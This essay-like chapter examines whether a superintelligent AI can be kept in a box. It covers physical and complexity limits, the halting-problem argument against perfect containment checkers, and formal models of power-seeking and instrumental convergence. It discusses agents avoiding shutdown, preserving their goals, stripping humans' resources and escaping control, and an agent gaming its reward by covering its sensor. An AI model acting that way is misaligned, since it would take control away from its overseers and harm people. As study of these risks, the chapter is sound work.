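Faster thinking shortens only the part of a task that consists of thinking. Suppose a ten-year project involves nine years of thought and one year of experiments that can't start early or run faster. An AI that thinks a million times faster finishes the thinking in under five minutes, then waits a year for the experiments. The project takes about one year instead of ten, and making the AI another million times faster would save less than five minutes.

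An advanced computer chip takes around three months to manufacture, which would be some 250,000 years for such an AI at Vinge's ratio. Concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength, or more than 75,000 years for the AI. If a gatekeeper took one minute to type a reply, the AI would wait almost two years.

The AI could use that time to find ways to need fewer experiments. It could analyse old results more thoroughly, choose tests that ruled out more theories, and ask for many tests at once. How much this would save is unknown and would vary by field. Mathematics needs no experiments, whereas a study of how a drug affects people over five years takes five years unless an earlier sign reliably predicts the result.

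While the AI is in the box, people also have to do the physical work, and they can refuse or take their time. Vinge's prisoner could prepare "helpful advice" very quickly, but the masters would follow it at their own pace.

### How far away the physical ceilings are

Physics also limits computation itself. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, equal to *kT* ln 2. Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, *T* is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 300 K, a warm room, the minimum is

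1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Suppose that a very large data centre has 946 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. A megawatt is a million joules per second, so at Landauer's bound that power could erase

9.46 × 10⁸ ÷ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁹ bits per second.

Real machines fall far short of this. Recent AI chips perform very roughly 10¹² multiplications or additions per joule, so a data centre of this size would perform about 10²¹ per second. If each operation erased around 1,000 bits, the bound would allow about 3.3 × 10²⁶ per second, some 350,000 times as many.

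If a mind of human ability needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the data centre could, with suitable software, run about a million such minds at human speed on present chips. At Landauer's bound, it could run more than 300 billion, around 40 times the number of people alive. These figures are only an illustration, because estimates for the brain differ by many orders of magnitude.

Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, so a computer that could undo its own steps might in principle avoid most of the energy use and exceed even this limit. The heat from computing matters more in the debate about what an AI would do to the Earth once it was free.

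Seth Lloyd, another physicist, published a much higher limit in 2000. Quantum mechanics restricts how fast any system can change from one distinguishable state to another, to at most 4*E*/*h* changes per second, where *E* is the system's energy and *h* is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. By Einstein's formula *E* = *mc*², one kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives

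4 × 9 × 10¹⁶ ÷ 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

That is more than 10²⁹ times the output of the whole data centre with present chips. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, which would use its entire mass as energy and so resemble an explosion.

The speed of light is a closer constraint, because it limits how fast the parts of a single mind can communicate. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, which a mind running a million times faster than a person would experience as one second. A thought that involved both ends of a large building would therefore feel slow. To such a mind, a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to take more than 18 hours, and a message to the Moon and its reply about a month.

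The fastest human nerves carry signals at around 100 metres a second, and light is about three million times faster. A machine the size of a brain and organised like one could therefore run perhaps three million times faster before the speed of light became an obstacle. Vinge's ratio is within that limit, but Yudkowsky's 60 billion exceeds it, because light would travel about five millimetres in each second of the mind's own time. His story allows for this by giving the captors' universe different physics, with computers far more powerful than ours can be.

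These physical limits are too high to be reassuring. A machine could improve on present ones by a factor of 100,000 without reaching any of the limits. If a boxed AI turns out to be too weak to escape, the reason will be its design, its data or its safeguards rather than Landauer's or Lloyd's limit.

### Hard problems after October 2026

Some writers have looked to computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, for a tighter limit. The class *P* contains yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size. The class *NP* contains those whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. Whether every problem in NP is also in P is an open question, known as P versus NP. Many planning and scheduling problems are at least as hard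 as anything in NP, so if P and NP differ, no intelligence could have a fast method for solving every case exactly.

The standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether *n* variables can each be set to true or false so that every condition in a list is met. Each condition names a value for each of three variables, and is met if at least one of them has its named value. Trying every combination takes up to 2^*n* attempts. With 100 variables, a machine that made 10²¹ attempts a second would need up to 40 years, and every ten further variables would multiply the time by about 1,000.

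The *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, is the conjecture that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. For some constant *c* greater than zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps on the hardest formulas with *n* variables. Researchers have shown that many other problems are hard by assuming it.

The hypothesis is false. OpenAI released a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic released its own soon afterwards. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal research model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, producing about 14 million tokens, or pieces of text. Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is harder than deciding whether there is one. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass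 then published a more elementary proof in 18 pages. Mazor and Pass wrote that the main ideas behind its constructions were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively.

The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows in proportion to *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), instead of *n* as in exhaustive search. This reduces the exponent by a factor of about √(log *n*) / log log *n*, which grows without limit but very slowly. For a million variables, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, the factor is 4.5 ÷ 4.3, which is almost no saving.

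Stefan Szeider of TU Wien found, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026), that the version of the algorithm with the best bound is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store a problem large enough for the new method to make a difference.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), points out that the result also gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of *n* cities. The best algorithms still take roughly 2^*n* steps. Fortnow adds that the consequences people had drawn from the hypothesis may still be true, though the hypothesis no longer supports them.

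Two other widely held beliefs turned out to be false at about the same time. Researchers had thought that the exponent in the running time could not go below 2 for finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, or below 3 for finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network.

These results also weaken confidence in other limits that nobody has proved. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from about two years earlier that gives reasons for believing the conjectures. The first is that many people had tried and failed to find faster algorithms, which the draft calls worth noting but not mathematical evidence. AI models then succeeded where people had failed for decades. The argument that a superintelligence could not solve some problem because no human can relies on the same kind of evidence.

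P versus NP remains open, but the case that the two classes differ is somewhat stronger than the case for the conjectures about number lists and shortest paths. According to the same draft, a fast algorithm for the general satisfiability problem would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP. The other conjectures had no comparable support, since each covered only some 15 to 20 equivalent problems.

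AI has also proved that one limit on computation exists. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the conjecture as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the *permanent*, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers by adding up many products. *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) explains that if a method uses only addition and multiplication, the number of steps it needs to compute the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's size as the table grows.

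Even a proof that P and NP differ would be limited reassurance about a boxed AI. It would show that no fast algorithm exactly solves every case of an NP-hard problem, but programs already solve many large satisfiability problems from industry, which are easier than the worst cases. An AI would also seldom need a perfect answer to carry out a plan. In the travelling salesman problem, if distances behave like those on a map, a fast method guarantees a route at most 50% longer than the shortest.

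The results of 2026 therefore weaken arguments that rest on unproved assumptions about how much computation a problem needs, including the expectation that accurate chemistry calculations will always take too much computation, which rests partly on the methods people happen to know. The results don't affect the other three limits. A faster algorithm can't recover a fact that left no trace in the data, predict a thirteenth bounce from a position known only to the width of an atom, or make concrete set sooner.

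## The halting-problem argument about containment

A gatekeeper who didn't trust their own judgement might want a program to inspect the AI and report whether it was safe to release. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) that no program can do this for every AI and every situation. Their journal version, published under the same title in 2021, has the same proof and more careful wording. In it, they suppose that the box holds perfectly and that experts can test the AI before deciding whether to let it out, and they ask whether the experts could ever guarantee that the AI was harmless.

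### Programs that never stop

Some programs finish and others run forever. It's easy to tell that a program will finish if it only prints one word, or that it will run forever if it keeps adding 1 to a number with no instruction to stop. Other cases are much harder. For example, a program could search for positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n*, and stop when it finds them. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 that no such numbers exist, which would mean that the program runs forever, but mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

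The *halting problem* is to find one procedure that can always determine correctly, in finite time, whether any given program would stop on any given input. Running the program and waiting gives an answer only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year could still stop later.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. A modern version of the argument starts by assuming that a perfect halting-checker exists. A programmer could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text. If the answer is yes, the contrary program runs forever, and if the answer is no, it stops. When given its own text, the contrary program does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, so the checker cannot be perfect.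 *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue fails as soon as one author looks up the entry and does the opposite.

### From stopping to harming

In the paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, a superintelligent machine is a program *R* that receives an input *D*, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to its output. Containing it would take two functions. *Harm(R, D)* would report whether running *R* on *D* would harm humans, and *Control(R, D)* would block the run if so and allow it otherwise. The proof shows that a perfect version of *Harm* would solve the halting problem:

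1. Suppose that *Harm* exists, and gives a correct yes or no for every program and input in a finite time.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. *T* runs in isolation, so it can't hurt anybody by itself.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, which runs *T* on *I* and then, if *T* finishes, carries out an instruction that harms people.
4. *HaltHarm* harms people exactly when *T* stops, because if *T* runs forever, *HaltHarm* never reaches the harmful instruction.
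5. Ask *Harm* about *HaltHarm*. A yes means that *T* stops, and a no means that it runs forever.
6. *Harm* would therefore settle whether any program stops on any input. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so *Harm* can't exist.

The argument works even if nobody runs *HaltHarm*. It also holds no matter how the checker reaches its answers, so using a second superintelligence as the checker would not help.

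The halting problem makes many other questions about programs unanswerable in the same way. *Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result to any property of what a program computes that some programs have and others lack. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds 1 to a number. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to automated content moderation, code review and AI alignment checks, none of which can come with a total guarantee. Alfonseca and colleagues use the theorem to argue that people might not be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived.

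### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a checker that covers every program, always answers yes or no, and is never wrong. Giving up any one of these requirements makes a checker possible.

A checker need not cover every program, because a laboratory wants to know about one particular system. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers have likewise proved that a particular operating system meets its specification. A reply in the forum thread *Rice’s Theorem says that AIs can’t determine much* makes the same point with a program that only returns zero, which obviously halts.

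An example from the 2021 paper also shows how much people can learn without a general method. A *busy beaver* is a program for a very simple computer. It starts with a blank tape, eventually stops, and writes at least as many symbols as any other program of its size that stops. Finding one requires knowing which programs stop, and no single method can determine that for every size. When the paper came out, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration solved the case, confirming that no five-state program could beat the record holder, which writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps.

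A checker may also sometimes answer "unknown". A laboratory could then run only the programs that the checker had found harmless, which would block some harmless programs but let no harmful ones through. In the extreme case, blocking every program prevents all harm and needs no computation. Alfonseca and colleagues exclude this solution by defining a control strategy as one that allows every harmless program to act. Their theorem therefore concerns perfect sorting of harmful from harmless programs, which is a much stronger requirement than containing a dangerous system.

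Finally, a checker might be allowed occasional errors. According to the 2021 paper, approximate methods could at best make the error rate as low as anyone likes, but never zero. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) argues that impossibility results for perfect safety generally survive when a small error is allowed. Whether they do depends on what the error rate measures. No checker that makes random choices can have a 99% chance of being right about every program, because calculating its more likely answer each time would give a perfect checker. But a checker that fails on only a small share of programs can exist. In 2006 Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov found a method that settles the halting problem for nearly all programs on one standard model of a computer.

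Their method succeeds because most randomly chosen programs for that computer soon do something trivial, such as running off the end of the tape. This supports the objection that worst-case results are a poor guide to typical cases. But an AI trained to be capable is not a randomly chosen program, so a low average error rate across such programs gives little assurance that the method would work on it.

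The theorem also does not imply that any machine will escape. *HaltHarm* has no intelligence or goals, and the proof does not describe a way out of a box. In an article by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compares controlling an AI of human ability to controlling a human being in all circumstances. Nobody can do that, but prisons hold most of their inmates even though they cannot predict everything those inmates will do.

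The 2016 abstract called containment impossible in principle, while the 2021 abstract says this only of "total containment". The journal version adds that the halting problem doesn't make every program unpredictable. The Max Planck Society's press release had a bolder headline, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, but its text correctly reports that no single algorithm can solve the problem.

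### Finite computers and ordinary software

Turing's proof concerns machines with unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with *M* bits of memory can be in only 2^*M* states. If it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^*M* steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat itself forever. So an observer can, in principle, always find out whether a program on a real computer stops.

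In practice this seldom helps. A computer with 80 bits of memory has about 10^24 possible states, and a checker that examined 10^21 a second would need 20 minutes. With 300 bits, enough to store fewer than 40 letters of text, it would need more than 10^61 years. Melo and colleagues add that the checker needs a larger computer than the one it is checking, and that checking this larger computer would require an even larger one.

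For real machines, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation needed to try every possibility. But a proof can be far shorter than an exhaustive check. For example, we can prove that the sum of two even numbers is always even without adding up every pair.

The theorem applies equally to ordinary software. Nobody can prove that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, and people use their phones anyway. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the same confidence might not be justified for a superintelligence. That is reasonable, but not because of the theorem. People have long experience with phone apps, and few apps could do anything so destructive even by accident. A misaligned AI might be both capable of great harm and able to work out what its inspectors were looking for.

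The paper extends its argument from programs in general to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any other program and could do at least one thing that harms people. CSER replies that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. Even a machine that can run any program can still be predictable in the ways that matter. Suppose a machine simulates whatever program it receives, deletes the result and displays the word "done". There is no general way to tell whether the simulation will finish, but an inspector can see from the code that the machine will never display anything else.

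*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026) uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. The example of the machine that displays "done" is a reason for caution about this argument too, because some questions about a system can be unanswerable even when the ones its guards care about are easy to answer.

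CSER's reply is also limited, because it works best for programs people have written to be understood. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks humans would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligent machine that arrived as a black box from outer space. Russell takes comfort in the fact that people choose what they build, but Fox worries that developers understand modern AI models so poorly that they might as well have come from space. A trained model is a particular program, but it consists largely of billions of numbers that no one chose individually, and nobody knows how to prove much about what it will do.

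A proof of safety would also need an exact definition of harm, which a real laboratory would have to write. Alfonseca and colleagues assume they already have one, which makes their result stronger because the checker fails even with that definition.

### Later formal work

Fox's main contribution is to ask which properties Rice's theorem covers. The theorem applies to *semantic* properties, which depend only on the outputs a program gives for each input, but not automatically to *syntactic* ones, which also depend on how the program is written or how it runs. Fox argues that containment is probably syntactic. Two programs might give the same harmless answer, but if only one of them first writes a secret into its memory and erases it, anyone who could watch the memory would learn the secret from that program. Intelligence may be syntactic too, since a chatbot that took a year to answer each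 question would hardly seem intelligent, however good its answers were.

Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether a general test for containment or intelligence is possible. Some syntactic properties are undecidable too, and Fox expects containment to be one of them, partly because of Yudkowsky's gatekeeper games. But those games are evidence about persuasion, not about whether a general test exists. Fox's objection doesn't refute the *HaltHarm* proof, which doesn't use Rice's theorem and needs only the paper's own meaning of harm.

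Melo and colleagues accept that no one can check an arbitrary AI and propose building AI systems that always stop. A language model does a fixed amount of work for each piece of text, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never finish unless something limits the number of calls. If the system always stops, a second program can check each output before release and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. They acknowledge that stopping doesn't make a system aligned, and that somebody still has to define which outputs the second program should accept. Checking outputs one at a time could also miss harm that several outputs would cause only in combination.

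Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. If the rewriting is unrestricted, no general procedure can determine from a version that has passed inspection whether the next version will also be safe. Testing can't guarantee safety either, because for any finite set of tests there is a program that passes them all and misbehaves on some other input. Gumbau Mezquita adds that this doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

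The paper also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first. To judge everything a general AI might do, the supervisor would have to be a general AI itself, and would then need its own supervisor. But this regress arises only if the supervisor has to decide every case. The paper also discusses *proof-carrying code*, which requires the AI to supply a proof that what it proposes is safe. Checking a proof is mechanical even if finding it takes great intelligence, so a simple program could supervise a far more capable one by refusing anything without a valid proof. However, the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs were too long or too hard to find.

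Fox argues that no physical machine can compute what a Turing machine can't, so a boxed AI could not solve the halting problem either. The AI would not need to solve it to escape, because it needs only one way out. Chaos, missing data and slow experiments would still limit what it can do. The halting problem matters for the people trying to contain the AI, because no computer can give them certainty about every possible program.

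## A formal model of an agent that does not care about humans

Nobody can certify every possible program as harmless, but it may be possible to work out what one kind of agent would do if it got out. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to do this with a simple mathematical model of an agent that is indifferent to humans. They were answering writers who expected such an agent to be harmless. The physicist Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave humanity alone. Mark Waser and J. Storrs Hall thought AI systems would behave ethically because cooperation and trade are useful for almost any goal.

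Other critics held that nobody can predict a superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that someone playing a far stronger chess program can predict that it will win without knowing its next move. They likewise use their model to predict only what the world would look like after the agent has acted, without specifying its exact plans.

### Regions and resources

The model divides the universe into regions, each of which is in some state. At every step, the agent picks an action for each region. It also has a pool of resources to divide among the regions. The actions available in a region depend on the resources the agent sends there, and those actions can consume or produce resources. Resources include energy, matter, technologies, and the means of travelling to regions that the agent can't yet affect.

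The agent gives the final state of each region a score and picks the plan with the highest total:

*U* = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ)

Here *s*₁ is the final state of the first region, and *U*₁ is the agent's score for that state. The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives every state of that region the same score. In that case, its only possible reason to act there is to get resources to use elsewhere.

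Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it gives back all the resources it borrows and produces some extra. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later collect more than that. The paper proves three theorems:

1. If a region that the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and one of the agent's best plans leaves the necessary resources idle, then at least one best plan takes resources from that region.
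2. If the extra resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every best plan takes resources from the region.
3. The second result still holds for an agent that cares about the region, as long as its gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the proofs are not difficult and that the results will seem trivial to anyone who already agrees with Omohundro. But the results mean that Tipler would have to show that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yielded, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares find implausible on a planet with so much sunlight and living matter. The far greater energy available elsewhere is not enough to make his case, because the agent could take that energy and the Earth's as well. Trade would protect people only while it brought the agent more than force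 would.

The second and third theorems show only that every best plan takes something from the region, and how much it takes depends on the details. An agent that put up a single solar panel in a desert would satisfy both theorems.

### A universe of twenty bits

The paper illustrates the theorems with a toy universe in which each region is a row of bits. A bit is 0, 1 or X, where X means used up. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it values.

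Suppose there are two regions of ten bits each. People live in the first, where every bit is 1. In the second, every bit starts at 0, and the agent gets one point for each bit that is 1 at the end. The agent starts with no energy.

If the agent stays out of the humans' region, it has to burn part of its own. Burning five bits gives it enough energy to turn the other five into 1s, for five points. If it burns the humans' ten bits instead, it can turn all ten of its own into 1s and score ten points. An agent indifferent to the humans' region therefore burns everything in it.

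Suppose the agent also gives some weight, *w*, to each 1 in the humans' region. Leaving the region alone is then worth 5 + 10*w* points, and burning it all is still worth 10.

| Weight on each human bit (*w*) | Points for leaving the region alone | Points for burning it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 10 |

The agent spares the region if *w* is more than 0.5, that is, if it values a human bit more than half as much as one of its own. Burning only part of the region is never better than both sparing it and burning all of it, since every two bits burned add one point elsewhere and lose 2*w* points in the region. The third theorem gives the same threshold here. Burning the region gains 5 points elsewhere, and what happens in the region can change the agent's score by at most 10*w* points, which is less than 5 whenever *w* is below 0.5.

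The threshold falls if extracting the resources takes energy. Suppose extracting the humans' bits uses six of the ten units of energy they yield. The other four units raise the agent's score from five points to seven, so any weight above 0.2 protects the region. If extraction used all ten units, even an indifferent agent would have no reason to extract them.

An indifferent agent that always picks the highest total will burn the humans' region even if it has abundant resources elsewhere. With a million regions like its own, it can score 5,000,000 points without touching the humans' region or 5,000,005 by burning it, an improvement of one part in a million. An agent with even slight concern for people might well give up so small a gain, but how much a real AI would have to give up is disputed.

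### A large weight on the wrong thing

The people in this example are lucky, because the agent happens to value the 1s they already have. Suppose instead that they can live only if their region has five 1s and five 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that, however much weight the agent gives the region, every best plan then leaves at most one 0 there, which destroys the pattern the people need. The agent burns the region for energy if the weight is low, and burns the 0s or turns them into 1s if the weight is high.

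In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that the model assumes most of what it seems to prove. He remarks that he cares little for coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning, so nobody should be surprised that an AI with no concern for people would treat them badly. The model also gives no reason to expect a low weight on the humans' region. Thorstad argues that designers would set the weight and could easily make it large, and the agent would then move resources into the region.

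Thorstad is right that we can't infer from the theorems which goals an AI will have. But a large weight protects people only if the agent values having the region in roughly the form they need. Developers can't simply set such a weight in a trained model or look up exactly what the model has learned to value.

He also objects to a "wise fool", an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but with goals too crude to include a rule against doing so. This objection is stronger against the toy universe than against the theorems, which allow the agent to score a region in any way. An agent that gave enough weight to leaving people's homes as they are would leave them alone. But the theorems exclude an agent that refuses certain acts regardless of the outcome, because the model scores only the final state of each region.

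Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge other limits. Their agent finds the best plan without error, which no real system could do. It also stands outside the universe it acts on, so the model has no natural way to represent the agent's own survival.

### Counting goals instead of assuming one

*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems, extends the chess robot example. If the robot expected its maker to keep trying to unplug it, it would have a reason to kill the maker. The example describes an indifferent agent but leaves out what the agent would lose by killing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include such losses in the argument and show that they can change the result.

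Neither argument shows how many goals would lead to the same behaviour. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, addressed this by comparing large numbers of goals. In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, each with some reward, and follows the route that gives it the most reward over time. The paper defines a state's *power* as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals.

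The following map is a simplified version of their example:

```
start ---> OFF
start ---> corridor ---> room A
                    ---> room B
```

Suppose an agent can either switch itself off or enter a corridor and then settle in room A or room B. All three endings are permanent, and the agent cares only about where it ends up. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the endings. Switching off gets the highest reward in two of them, and one of the rooms gets it in the other four. The agent therefore enters the corridor under four of the six assignments, even though none of them includes a separate reward for survival.

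The same example illustrates power. If each reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent can expect a reward of 1/2 from OFF. It can expect 2/3 from the corridor, because it can pick the better of two rooms. With nine rooms instead of two, it could expect 9/10 from the corridor, and OFF would be the best ending for only one goal in ten.

The general theorem covers cases where the options that follow one move include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, as the two rooms include a copy of the single ending OFF. If we shuffle any goal's rewards among the states in every possible way, then under conditions that the corridor meets, at least as many of the shuffled goals favour the first move as favour the second. An agent that is off can usually reach only one state, so most goals favour staying on. The result does not require the machine to have anything like a human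 fear of death.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, later extended the argument from agents that always find the best plan to any system whose choices depend on the expected value of outcomes. In its example, the video game Pac-Man, most ways of assigning rewards make it best to stay alive for at least one more step.

Turner's theorem is broader than the model of regions, but it doesn't include humans or the resources they need. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. The two results can't be combined to prove that most goals lead to human extinction, because the theorem is about keeping options open, while the model of regions is about agents with little or no concern for people.

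Both models assume that an agent acts as if it were maximising a score. Omohundro defends this assumption by arguing that inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who would rather be in Memphis than New York, in New York than Chicago, and in Chicago than Memphis could drive in circles for ever. A system able to inspect and improve itself would therefore have reason to remove such inconsistencies. Researchers disagree about whether this incentive would be strong enough to turn real AI systems into maximisers.

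### Useful, pursued, and pursued to the end

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

1. Power would help with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. Many would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently and catastrophically disempowered.

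Thorstad doesn't dispute the first claim. The second is harder to establish, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, since he also cares about other people and the law. The third claim is even stronger. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank to get money, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. He argues that neither informal arguments nor the theorems support this third claim well, and predictions of catastrophe depend on it.

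He has three objections to using Turner's theorem for this purpose. The first is that the theorem supports the claim that an AI would tend to avoid shutdown, which doesn't show that it would try to take control. Avoiding shutdown matters a great deal if an AI is already trying to take control, since nobody could then easily stop it.

The second objection adds a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it can move freely among many harmless states, such as counting different sheep. If fifty dream rooms are added to the map above, one of them will be the best ending under 50 of every 53 goals. If counting goals predicted behaviour well, developers could make most AI systems harmless by telling them about Dreamland. If counting goals fails here because a sensible agent would see that the dream rooms are much alike, the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

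The objection shows that the count depends on how finely the states are divided and should not be read as a probability. It weakens Omohundro's original point less, because a robot whose goal is to win future games of chess can't win them while it is off, however the states are divided.

Thorstad's third objection is that agents don't get their goals by shuffling the values they place on outcomes. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values he places on these two outcomes would make him prefer to rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. The same applies to an AI, which gets its goals from training that developers choose with some care.

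I think the third objection is the strongest, but it makes the answer depend on how well training works. Thorstad discusses an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few unwatered tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He expects mistakes like this to become rarer as systems learn to understand what people mean, and reports that GPT-4o, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, refused to consider giving everyone tumours for research. The refusal is good evidence that the model could tell such a plan was wrong, but much weaker evidence of what a capable agent would do with real power and a difficult task.

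*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by the philosopher Nate Sharadin, raises a more basic difficulty. Bostrom's argument assumes that power or survival would *promote* an agent's goals, so it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. Sharadin argues that philosophers' existing accounts do not support the dangerous version of the instrumental convergence thesis.

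### Agents with random desires

*Instrumental Divergence* (2024), by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, starts from the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence can go with almost any goal. If so, and if nobody has designed the goals of a superintelligent agent called Sia, we might treat her desires as a random draw from all possible desires. Gallow asks what we could then predict about her choices.

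Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow, but Gallow isn't trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, if Sia wants only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would delay the delivery.

Gallow proves that, in a one-off choice between any two acts, random desires are exactly as likely to favour one as the other, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing the Macarena. With three acts to choose from, Sia has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one, and with four, at least 12.5%. These minimum chances would be alarming if one of the acts were catastrophic, so the result is not a good reason to build an AI with random desires. But it does show that randomness alone doesn't make the catastrophic act the likely one.

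Gallow finds that, more generally, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance and towards choices that give her more choices later. In many situations, she also leans towards keeping her present desires.

The last of these works in the same way as the corridor. Suppose that Sia will later choose between *a* and *b*, and that changing her desires now would make her choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever outcome she likes better. If she changes them, she gets *a* with altered desires. When we have no reason to expect her to prefer any of these three possible results, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues, however, that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

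These tendencies can be strong in particular cases. Suppose a game offers Sia one prize a day for 30 days and ends as soon as she takes one. She will take the first prize only if she likes it best. If we know nothing about her tastes, the chance of that is one in 30, so she is very likely to wait.

But Sia can prefer having more choices later without preferring to survive. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Far more plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so a Sia who picks a whole plan in advance is likely to play. Killing everyone might also reduce the number of choices she faces later, since dealing with other people requires many decisions.

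The tendencies can also conflict. A plan that leads to many later choices often leaves more to chance, and Gallow told a critic in an online discussion that it was unclear which effect would be stronger. Even if one is stronger, an act can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to pick a number up to a billion will choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they will seldom choose either.

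*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the human power to override an AI is a disadvantage to the AI whatever its goal. This argument doesn't depend on drawing goals at random, so it avoids some of Gallow's objections. But the paper accepts part of Gallow's criticism and concedes that knowing the direction of a pressure but not its size gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

### When more power can't be compared with less

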